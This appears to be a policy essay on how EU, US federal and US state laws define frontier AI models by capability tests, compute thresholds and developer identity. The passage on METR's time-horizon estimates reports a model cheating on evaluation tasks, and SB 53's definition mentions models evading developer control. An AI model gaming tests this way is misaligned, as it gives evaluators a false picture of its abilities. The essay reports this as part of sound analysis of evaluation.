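Under the Act, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can reject the argument if the provider does not support it well enough. A provider can ask for a reassessment on new grounds no sooner than six months after a designation. The burden of proof therefore falls on the company, which knows the most about the model but also has an incentive to present it as harmless.

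The rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission does not seem to have designated any model during the rest of that year. It had little need to, because the compute threshold already covers the leading developers' largest models. Designation is most useful for a model that is unusually capable for its size.

### The classified threshold of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on capability tests more completely than any of the others. It requires several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a "covered frontier model" is one that passes a threshold on those tests. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other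 officials. The order sets no compute figure or minimum size, and the threshold does not cover biological weapons.

The narrow focus reflects events that spring. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* recounts that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which are unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. An early draft of the order would have made government review compulsory, and a later one asked for 90 days of access, but the signed version is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners. The order also states that none of this authorises compulsory licensing.

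The agencies' 60-day deadline was 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they met it, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official had confirmed only that the framework was final. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. By then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company had submitted its new Astra model for review and found the process productive. Neither companies nor the government have to publish results or disclose who has taken part.

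The NSA wants broad access to AI models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in late August that the agency was taking a key role in the programme and that its deputy director would not name the participating companies. No official appears to have publicly identified any model as a covered frontier model, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra is one, even though OpenAI submitted it.

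Some of this secrecy is sensible, because published test questions could end up in a model's training data, and a detailed cyber benchmark might show attackers what the government considers hard to defend. But when the threshold itself is secret, developers can't work out whether they are near it, and small developers have the least chance of finding out informally. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies have read the rules, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

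De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable but objects to the lack of published thresholds and time limits. For decades, she notes, the US government published the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels at which export controls applied, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She thinks officials could likewise publish the cyber capabilities that trigger a review without publishing the tests.

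The administration has also acted against particular models outside the framework. Ten days after signing the order, it required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched the models off for all customers. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) dates the controls from 12 to 30 June. The framework was unfinished at the time, so a developer relying only on the definition of a covered frontier model would have had a poor idea of what the government might do.

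The accord that six companies signed with the White House on 29 September applies to the companies themselves, so it avoids the problem of classifying models. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the signatories agreed to monitor their models for biological, chemical and cyber threats. The accord is voluntary, like the June framework.

### How much harm, and compared with what

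California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

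California uses a compute figure to determine which models the law covers. This definition is meant to show developers what to look for. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state has set the amount of harm and left companies to work out what level of ability would cause it.

Not all companies use the same threshold for severe harm. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined it as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under Californian law but fall well short of OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is more concrete. A model reaches it if it gives novices, meaning people with a basic technical background,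 meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

Anthropic had a similar threshold, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain such weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed this threshold, but it applied stricter protections because it could not rule that out. In practice, "could possess" tends to mean that a developer acts once its tests no longer make it confident that a model is safe, which may be long before anyone shows that the model is dangerous.

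A definition based on "help" also has to specify what that help is compared with. During the June dispute over Anthropic's models, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift its restrictions, in a letter reported in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). They described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for the same work.

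The letter's argument is no defence if the test is whether a model could do severe harm, because a model that can break into a power station is dangerous however many others can do the same. It is a good defence if the test is how much harm the model adds, since attackers without Mythos would turn to something else. But a regulator who accepted this argument every time would be back to a relative test. Each new model would be allowed because it was only slightly more dangerous than what was already available, and the total danger could grow a great deal without any single model adding much.

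OpenAI and California both guard against this by choosing an older or narrower point of comparison. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. California's SB 53 leaves out risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. A developer therefore can't defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information.

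### Narrow models

A narrow model, such as one trained only on DNA or protein sequences, may still help an expert design something dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately exclude such models from their definition, giving as examples models that optimise for the toxicity of compounds or the virulence of pathogens. They think existing laws and more targeted rules will deal with these models better, because anyone who builds one intends the harm or should at least foresee it. A developer's state of mind is also easier to establish when the model has only one use.

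This is convincing for a model built to find poisons, but less so for a general biological design tool, whose developers may want only to cure diseases. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released a DNA model called Evo 2 in 2025. Its developers plainly meant no harm, but they thought the risk of misuse serious enough to exclude the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, even though this made the model less useful. A law that relies on bad intentions would not cover a similar model from well-meaning but less careful developers.

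Most official definitions follow the 2023 paper in requiring generality:

| Definition | Does the model have to be general? | Could a biology-only model qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Yes | No, the authors want separate rules |
| US order of October 2023 | Yes | Hardly, but a separate and much lower compute threshold for reporting applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences |
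| EU AI Act | Yes | Probably not, although Annex XIII mentions biological sequences |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No |
| US order of June 2026 | No | No, because only cyber capability counts |

The June 2026 order differs from the other definitions in which models it covers. Its threshold applies to "AI models" of any kind, so a program that could only break into computers might well be a covered frontier model, although a biological model could not be, however dangerous it was.

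There are practical arguments for excluding biological models. They tend to be much smaller than the leading chatbots, universities build many of them, and rules written for a company with thousands of employees would suit a university laboratory badly. They also generally require expertise to use, whereas the worry about chatbots is largely that they help novices. That last argument is getting weaker, because a general model that can run software might operate a biological model for a novice. A regulator who tested only the chatbot, without access to the biological model, would miss the danger of the two combined.

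### Why capability is hard to use as a legal line

A capability test comes late, because a developer can only test a model that exists. By then the developer has paid for the training, and thieves have had a chance to steal the weights. A duty to protect a model during training therefore can't depend on a test of the finished model. Anderljung and colleagues suggest testing smaller versions first and checking the model at intervals while it trains. Both would give earlier warning, but if capabilities can appear suddenly, a reassuring result halfway through training is weak evidence about what the finished model will be able to do.

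Results also depend heavily on the set-up. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness (another word for a scaffold) and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure anything dangerous, but with the same scores on a cyber test whose pass mark was 80 per cent, the model would fail with one harness and pass with the other. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score is probably the better guide to what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker would use the best harness available.

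A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. If a law defined frontier models as those with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether Sol qualified would depend on the scoring rule. It isn't obvious which rule is right. Counting a cheating attempt as a success exaggerates the model's skill, because the model has not done the task. But finding a way round the rules of a test can itself take considerable ability, of a kind that a regulator might want to know about.

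Researchers who do this work acknowledge its limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very hard to ensure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that each step from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation, which she sums up as "a mess." The article also describes a lopsided relationship between outside evaluators and the companies they assess, with potential conflicts of interest.

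Tests are also more likely to underestimate a model's capabilities than to overestimate them. A model that breaks into a well-defended network during a test can clearly do so, but one that fails may have been given the wrong prompt or too little time. A test result is therefore closer to a minimum estimate of what the model can do than to a measurement of it, and later improvements to the model can make the result out of date. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a light version of the risk assessment on deployed models every three months or so. If the law defined frontier models by capability, a model could then become one long after its release, which is awkward if anyone can already download it.

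Tests also become less useful as models improve. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best leading model scored less than 1 per cent, but within six months Astra scored nearly perfectly on one harness. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so two of its three figures for Sol show little more than that the model exceeded the test's reliable range. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a low threshold, but not how far beyond the test's upper limit the model is. If harmless models pass too, the test is no longer useful for identifying dangerous ones. Someone then has to write a harder test, and a developer who began training a model under the old test may have to release it under the new one.

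### A cheap filter before the expensive test

The usual reply to these objections is that a regulator can first screen models with a crude measure that is easy to apply and known in advance, then run capability tests only on the models that the screen selects. De Mooy proposes this for the June framework, with a public screen based on computing power or capability that officials would update over time. The European rules already work roughly this way.

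The filter can be quite inaccurate as long as it errs toward catching too many models, because a harmless model that is caught faces only an unnecessary test and perhaps some delay, while a dangerous one that is missed is never tested. Its threshold should therefore be low enough to catch many models that turn out to be safe. Crossing it should trigger testing, with the heavier duties reserved for models that do badly in the tests. A filter also solves part of the timing problem, because a developer who expects to cross the threshold can arrange security and testing before training starts.

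Filtering by training compute works much less well for small models. A biological model, or a general model distilled from a stronger one, may need far less compute than the systems the filter is designed to catch. Lowering the threshold enough to include such models would also cover many ordinary chatbots. The 2023 order set a separate threshold for biology, and a regulator could do the same for other fields it knew to be dangerous. But if a small general model has an ability nobody expected, there is no obvious field for which to set a separate threshold.

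## Drawing the line by training compute

Most legislators who wanted an easy-to-apply filter have chosen training compute. Compute does not measure a model's danger or ability, so the case for using it depends on how closely it tracks them.

### Why compute stands in for capability

A language model generally gets better if its developer gives it more parameters, more text to learn from, or both. Training compute, the number of operations used in training, is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so it combines the two in a single number. The European Commission uses compute partly for this reason in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how it interprets the EU AI Act.

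An annex to the guidelines gives examples of small models that show why parameter count alone would be a poor test. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train. Another has only 600 million parameters, about a sixth as many, but took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, nearly twice the compute, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text. The smaller model isn't necessarily better, because compute is a weak guide to capability when two models' compute differs by a factor of two. It is a reasonable guide when the difference is a factor of a hundred.

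LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as hard to manipulate and as the technical measure most closely correlated with performance. But it points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that definitions built on several layers of proxies easily drift from their purpose. It cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming at it. A company could stay out of the category by planning a training run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just short of the American threshold.

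### Counting the operations

For an ordinary large language model, the usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, because the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

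Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, the Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure for the model. That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 but less than half the American one of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with a model of this size, Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

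The formula needs adjusting for a "mixture-of-experts" model, in which each token passes through only a few sections of the network. The parameters in the other sections do no work on that token, so *P* has to be the number of active parameters instead of the total. Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. To find how much text it would need to reach 10^26, divide the threshold by six times the active parameters:

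*D* = 10^26 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14

Reaching the American threshold would take about 340 trillion tokens, 22 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. If all 1.05 trillion parameters were active, 16 trillion tokens would be enough. A developer could therefore build a very large model of this kind and stay well under the American threshold, at least until it added the compute for later stages of training. The model would pass the European threshold at about 34 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than the 36 trillion that developers used for two of the small models in the Commission's annex.

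A developer can also start from its hardware. The formula in the guidelines is:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they run in seconds, *H* is each chip's theoretical top speed, and *U* is the average fraction of that speed it achieves. Training one language model in the annex took 370,000 chip-hours on processors rated at 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at half their rated speed, the total comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 35 per cent, it would be only about 4.6 × 10^23.

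The European Commission accepts either method and allows a margin of error of 30 per cent, so a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith might actually have used slightly more than 10^25. Operations count equally whatever their precision, although modern chips perform low-precision arithmetic much faster. The American definitions count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid them by switching to integer arithmetic.

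### Which operations count

Pre-training was once nearly all of the work, and it didn't much matter what else a developer included. Now that developers put more computation into post-training, it matters more. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's general rule is that a provider should include all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Include | Leave out |
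|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's weights | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| Generating synthetic training data that the developer keeps private | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Training the teacher model in distillation |
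| | Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Synthetic data is text that a model has written. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100, because it needed the rejected samples to find the good ones. For the lower European threshold of 10^23, only computation that directly updates the weights counts, so synthetic data matters less.

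The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. The compute used to update the weights clearly counts. The compute used to generate the attempts probably counts too, since they resemble private synthetic data and the model could not learn without them. The 6 × *P* × *D* formula isn't much use here because a model may write many attempts for each one that changes its weights, so a developer would do better to count chip-hours.

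California's SB 53 explicitly counts compute from both the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. If a company used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model would become a frontier model partway through post-training. The statute has no list of exclusions like the Commission's, so it is less clear how a developer should treat compute used for synthetic data or a reward model.

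### When someone else modifies the model

Thousands of people fine-tune models built by other companies, and regulators have to decide when these people become responsible for the result. In Europe, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the Llama model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, equivalent to training it on another 5.2 trillion tokens, which very few people can afford. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that fine-tuning will make someone a provider only in exceptional circumstances.

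The threshold is a fraction because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would cover light changes to a huge model but not a complete overhaul of a small one.

Many modifiers don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't estimate it either, their threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. Someone who modified Llama without knowing its training compute would become the provider at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the threshold for a modifier who knew it. If the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too.

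California treats companies that modify existing models differently. Since compute from the original training run counts toward the threshold, a lightly fine-tuned copy of a frontier model still seems to be a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. On the natural reading, a small company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer, because it hasn't used that much compute itself.

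### The legal thresholds

The main thresholds differ in what happens to a model that falls below them:

| Law or order | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Can a model below it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose | Yes, if it is general enough |
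| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | The law presumes high-impact capabilities, but the provider can contest this | Yes, by designation |
| US order of October 2023, since revoked | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report to the government | No, unless the Commerce Department changed the conditions |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | A foundation model becomes a frontier model | No |

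The European figure of 10^23 is meant to mark where general-purpose models begin, far below the frontier. The Act's preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose, and 10^23 is roughly the compute developers use to train a model of that size. An earlier draft proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its original examples were academic or non-profit research models that the law was not meant to cover.

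The compute threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech meets the criterion because transcripts are text, but it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well. A chess program or a weather model doesn't meet the criterion, however much compute it uses, because it doesn't generate language or pictures. The output requirement therefore excludes many harmless scientific models that a rule based on compute alone would cover.

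President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because models in that field are smaller. The order has since been revoked, but the state laws kept the general threshold without the biological one.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, combined compute with other tests. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The final version dropped the performance test and required that a model both exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Governor Newsom vetoed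 the bill. SB 53, which he signed the following year, has neither a performance test nor a minimum training cost.

New York's RAISE Act was simplified in a similar way. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes the original version as a threshold like California's with two additions, a minimum compute cost of $100 million and coverage of distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 removed both and adopted California's wording. Illinois has since adopted the same definition in its SB 315, and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also uses it. In California, the heaviest duties also depend on a developer's revenue.

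Deleting the cost floor broadens New York's law over time, while deleting the clause on distillation narrows it. LawAI noted of SB 1047 that any training run above 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million in 2024, so a cost floor made no immediate difference, but it would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper. New York's law will cover those cheaper models. However, it will miss small models that learned from large ones, however capable they are, because it no longer has the distillation clause.

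### How many models are above each threshold

Epoch AI keeps the most widely used count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Because many companies don't disclose enough to calculate their models' training compute, its researchers first looked for models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest models known to exceed the threshold, such as the original GPT-4. They also searched Chinese leaderboards, then estimated each candidate's compute as well as they could. The method is somewhat circular, because the law uses compute to predict capability and the researchers use capability to find models with high compute. They could easily miss a badly trained model that used a great deal of compute but scored poorly.

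By June 2025, more than 30 models had been trained with over 10^25 FLOP. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. Sexton wrote in May 2026 that only a handful had crossed that threshold, but his sources dated from 2025, so there are probably more by now.

For a forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts with the largest training run expected each year. Its size depends on how much money the developer spends on hardware, how much computation a dollar buys and how long the run lasts. The researchers then assume that other models will be spread out below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, draw random samples from that distribution and count how many land above each threshold. They repeat this for three scenarios:

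| Scenario | Above 10^26 by 2027 | Above 10^26 by 2030 | Assumption about the largest hardware cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion, after investment levels off |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion, as past trends continue |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | About $1 trillion |

The range is wide, but even in the conservative scenario, six times as many models exceed the threshold in 2030 as in 2027. In the median scenario, the compute in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. The researchers lowered their investment assumptions for the median and aggressive scenarios after finding that the original ones implied an implausible demand for electricity.

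These figures cover only "notable" models, which have to be highly cited, widely used, expensive, state of the art or historically important. When Epoch published the forecast, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23, but only 156 met this standard. The forecast also counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, count as one model. A law that treated every new version as a separate model would cover more models.

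The European threshold will cover even more models. A separate 2025 forecast, which also used Epoch's database, modelled how new releases would be distributed by training compute and predicted that between 103 and 306 models would be above 10^25 by 2028. For 2030, Sexton quotes projections of 357 models above 10^25 and 239 above 10^26. If these are about right, two-thirds of the models over the European threshold will also be over the American one. The tenfold difference between the thresholds now decides whether a law covers dozens of models or a few, but it will matter much less by 2030.

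Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, concludes that a threshold intended for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. She also argues that 10^26 never had a strong technical basis, since no model on the market had reached it in 2023. That seems a little unfair, because setting a threshold just above existing models is a sensible way to catch the next generation, though it becomes outdated once that generation arrives.

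### Doing more with less training

A more serious objection is that dangerous models may fall below the threshold. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability each year. A capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 6 × 10^24 in 2028, below even the European threshold. The 2028 model would be as dangerous as the 2024 one, but no compute rule would cover it.

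OpenAI's GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which was released earlier the same year, but it probably took less compute to train. OpenAI has not published a figure for either model. If the estimate is right, it weakens the argument that the best models will always be above the threshold because leading companies will put any compute they save into larger training runs. The trend towards larger runs may well have resumed since, but a regulator can't assume that each new leading model will have used the most training compute so far.

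The performance test in the May 2024 version of SB 1047 tied the definition to what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, so the required level of ability would have stayed constant as training methods improved. But developers would have been less certain whether a model was covered, because they would have had to predict its benchmark performance before building it. The EU's simpler remedy for gains in training efficiency is designation, which has no equivalent in the American state laws.

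### Distillation

Distillation is the clearest way round a compute threshold. Suppose a company trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens generated by a much stronger teacher model with 49 billion active parameters. Training the student takes 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 3.6 × 10^23 operations. If the company keeps the generated text private, European rules also require it to count the compute used to generate it. This takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, which adds 2 × 10^23. The total is about 5.6 × 10^23, less than a seventeenth of the European threshold for systemic risk. The compute used to train the teacher, which may be a hundred times greater, doesn't count.

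One reason to leave out the teacher's compute is that a student usually learns only part of what its teacher can do. If the teacher's compute always counted in full, a tiny model trained on a few thousand chatbot answers could end up in the same category as the chatbot. A small company that buys access to a model also can't know how the developer trained it. But the exclusion means that a distilled model can have much of a frontier model's ability while its own training compute is far below the threshold. New York's original clause was an attempt to close this gap.

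Maldonado groups distillation with three other ways of deriving one model from another: quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely; pruning, which removes the less useful connections; and sparse upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts one. Distillation is the only one of the four where the original model's compute clearly doesn't count towards the legal threshold, because the other three start from that model's weights. The Commission counts the compute behind any reused weights, and California counts the original training run. A company that prunes its own frontier model therefore still has a frontier model, although someone who prunes another company's model may not be a frontier developer.

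### Compute spent on answering

Training compute also does not reflect how long a model works on a problem after training. A reasoning model that writes 100,000 tokens of intermediate steps may solve a problem it would get wrong if it had to answer immediately, though its training compute is the same in both cases. Maldonado notes that much of the cost of these models comes from answering questions rather than from training.

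Adding inference to the total wouldn't solve the problem. The Llama model has 405 billion parameters, so it needs about 8 × 10^16 operations to write 100,000 tokens. It would have to write nearly 500 million answers of that length to use as much compute as its training did. A total that included inference would therefore mainly measure how much a model was used, and would keep rising after release. A widely used customer-service chatbot might outrank a much more capable model with a few hundred users.

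A threshold for the compute used on a single answer would make more sense, but anyone who has downloaded a model can run it for as long as they like. It is probably better to leave inference compute out of the threshold and test models with at least as much time as a determined attacker could give them. Developers also have to train a model to use the extra time well, largely through reinforcement learning, and the compute used for that training counts towards the threshold.

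### Undisclosed compute

Developers can easily verify how much compute they used to train a model because they have the bills and the chip logs. This is much harder for anyone else, though supporters of compute thresholds often say that compute is easy to verify. Even among the notable new models of 2023, Epoch's database had training-compute figures for only 44 out of 70, and the largest companies now treat the details of their training runs as trade secrets.

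In the EU, a provider whose model passes 10^25 operations must report its estimate of the training compute to the Commission, to two significant figures, and explain its method. The public doesn't necessarily see the estimate. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a report on each new frontier model. The report must cover the languages the model supports and its intended uses, but need not give its training compute. Outsiders can see which models a company treats as frontier models. But if a company says nothing about a model, they have no direct way to tell whether training it took 9 × 10^25 operations or 2 × 10^26, and whistleblowers may be more useful for finding out than benchmark scores.

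### Knowing before the model exists

Despite these objections, compute still has its main advantage, which is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training a model. A large training run requires a company to reserve thousands of chips for weeks or months, so it has to estimate the compute anyway. The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. A provider whose estimate is above 10^25 has two weeks to notify the Commission. Otherwise, it has to keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, since later training might take it over the threshold.

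The arithmetic also lets most developers confirm with little effort that their models fall below a compute threshold. A university group planning a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens can calculate that training will use about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold for systemic risk. It doesn't need to commission a biology test or hire a lawyer to interpret "high-impact capabilities".

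In the EU, compute can serve as a first filter because the Commission can correct the result on either side of the threshold. In California, New York and Illinois, compute settles whether a model is a frontier model. A small distilled model that could help someone build a weapon would not be a frontier model in any of the three states, even if everyone agreed that it was dangerous. In SB 53's opening findings, the California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

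### A fixed threshold or a moving one

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep growing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest at the time of the forecast. Grok 3 had already passed 10^26 operations by then, so the largest run of 2030 would exceed 10^29. A 10^26 model would then be as small relative to the largest models as a 10^23 model was in 2025, and 10^23 is the threshold Europe now uses to identify ordinary general-purpose models.

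The alternative is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for instance at a tenth of it. By Epoch AI's count, about three notable models have met this standard in a typical year. Its median scenario has 11 in 2030, with 3 in the conservative scenario and 56 in the aggressive one. A regulator might therefore have about a dozen new models a year to examine, compared with a total of more than 200 above a fixed threshold of 10^26. At the median scenario's growth rate of 4.6 times a year, even the largest model would fall below a tenth of the new record after about 18 months.

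Like other relative tests, a moving threshold can leave a company unsure whether its model is covered, because the size of the largest run may be a rival's secret and the record might change during training. A single run could also release every other company from the rules. If one company trained a model with 20 times the compute of any before it, every earlier model would drop out of the category at once. A regulator could avoid most of the uncertainty by collecting figures in confidence and announcing a threshold each year, but dangerous models would still drop out.

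The EU combines the two approaches. The 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, and there are proposals to raise it. But a provider that contests its classification has to show that its model doesn't match the most advanced models at the time, and the Commission says this standard will rise as capabilities increase. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25. Each year, it should therefore become easier for a provider to contest the classification of a model just over the threshold, while the provider of a model at 50 times the threshold will probably have little chance. Safeguards don't help a provider's case, since the Commission regards them as a way of managing systemic risk and not as evidence that there is none.

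As training methods improve, models trained with 10^25 or 10^26 operations become more capable, so a regulator who wants to catch every model above a certain level of danger should lower the compute threshold over time. But the largest training runs are also growing, and more models pass any fixed threshold, so a regulator who wants to concentrate on a few leading models should raise it. Maldonado fairly complains both that the category will become too large and that efficient models will escape it, but no single compute threshold can solve both problems.

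## Which companies count as frontier labs

No law defines "frontier lab", so the best guide to its meaning is which companies people name. They almost always name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose main AI research group is Google DeepMind. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, calls these three "the labs" and describes their plan to set up a self-regulatory body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) covers the same plan. A policy paper from the advocacy group ARI (2026) also names the three as examples of leading developers. Anthropic applies the term to itself, calling its policy proposals the strongest "from any frontier lab or policymaker to date".

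Beyond those three, the count varies by source. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that five developers have agreed to let a US government centre test their new models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later. Sexton lists frontier models from seven labs, including one in France and one in China. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten firms in the United States alone produce frontier systems.

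### Four lists compared

The Frontier Model Forum's membership is one of the best-known lists of frontier labs. According to its *Membership* page, the Forum requires applicants to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, acknowledge publicly that these models pose risks, have safety reviews that could delay or stop a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. A very capable developer that is unwilling to meet the last three conditions will therefore not be a member. The page names six members, and the *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists a board member from each. In August 2026 the Forum's home page showed only the names of its four founders, but that may only reflect the page's layout.

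The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were open to a much wider group. Sixteen companies signed at the summit, and a few more joined later. Besides well-known American companies, the original signatories included Mistral from France, Zhipu AI from China, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Few people would call Samsung a frontier lab. The signatories were companies willing to make promises about frontier models, including some that might only build one in future.

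Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

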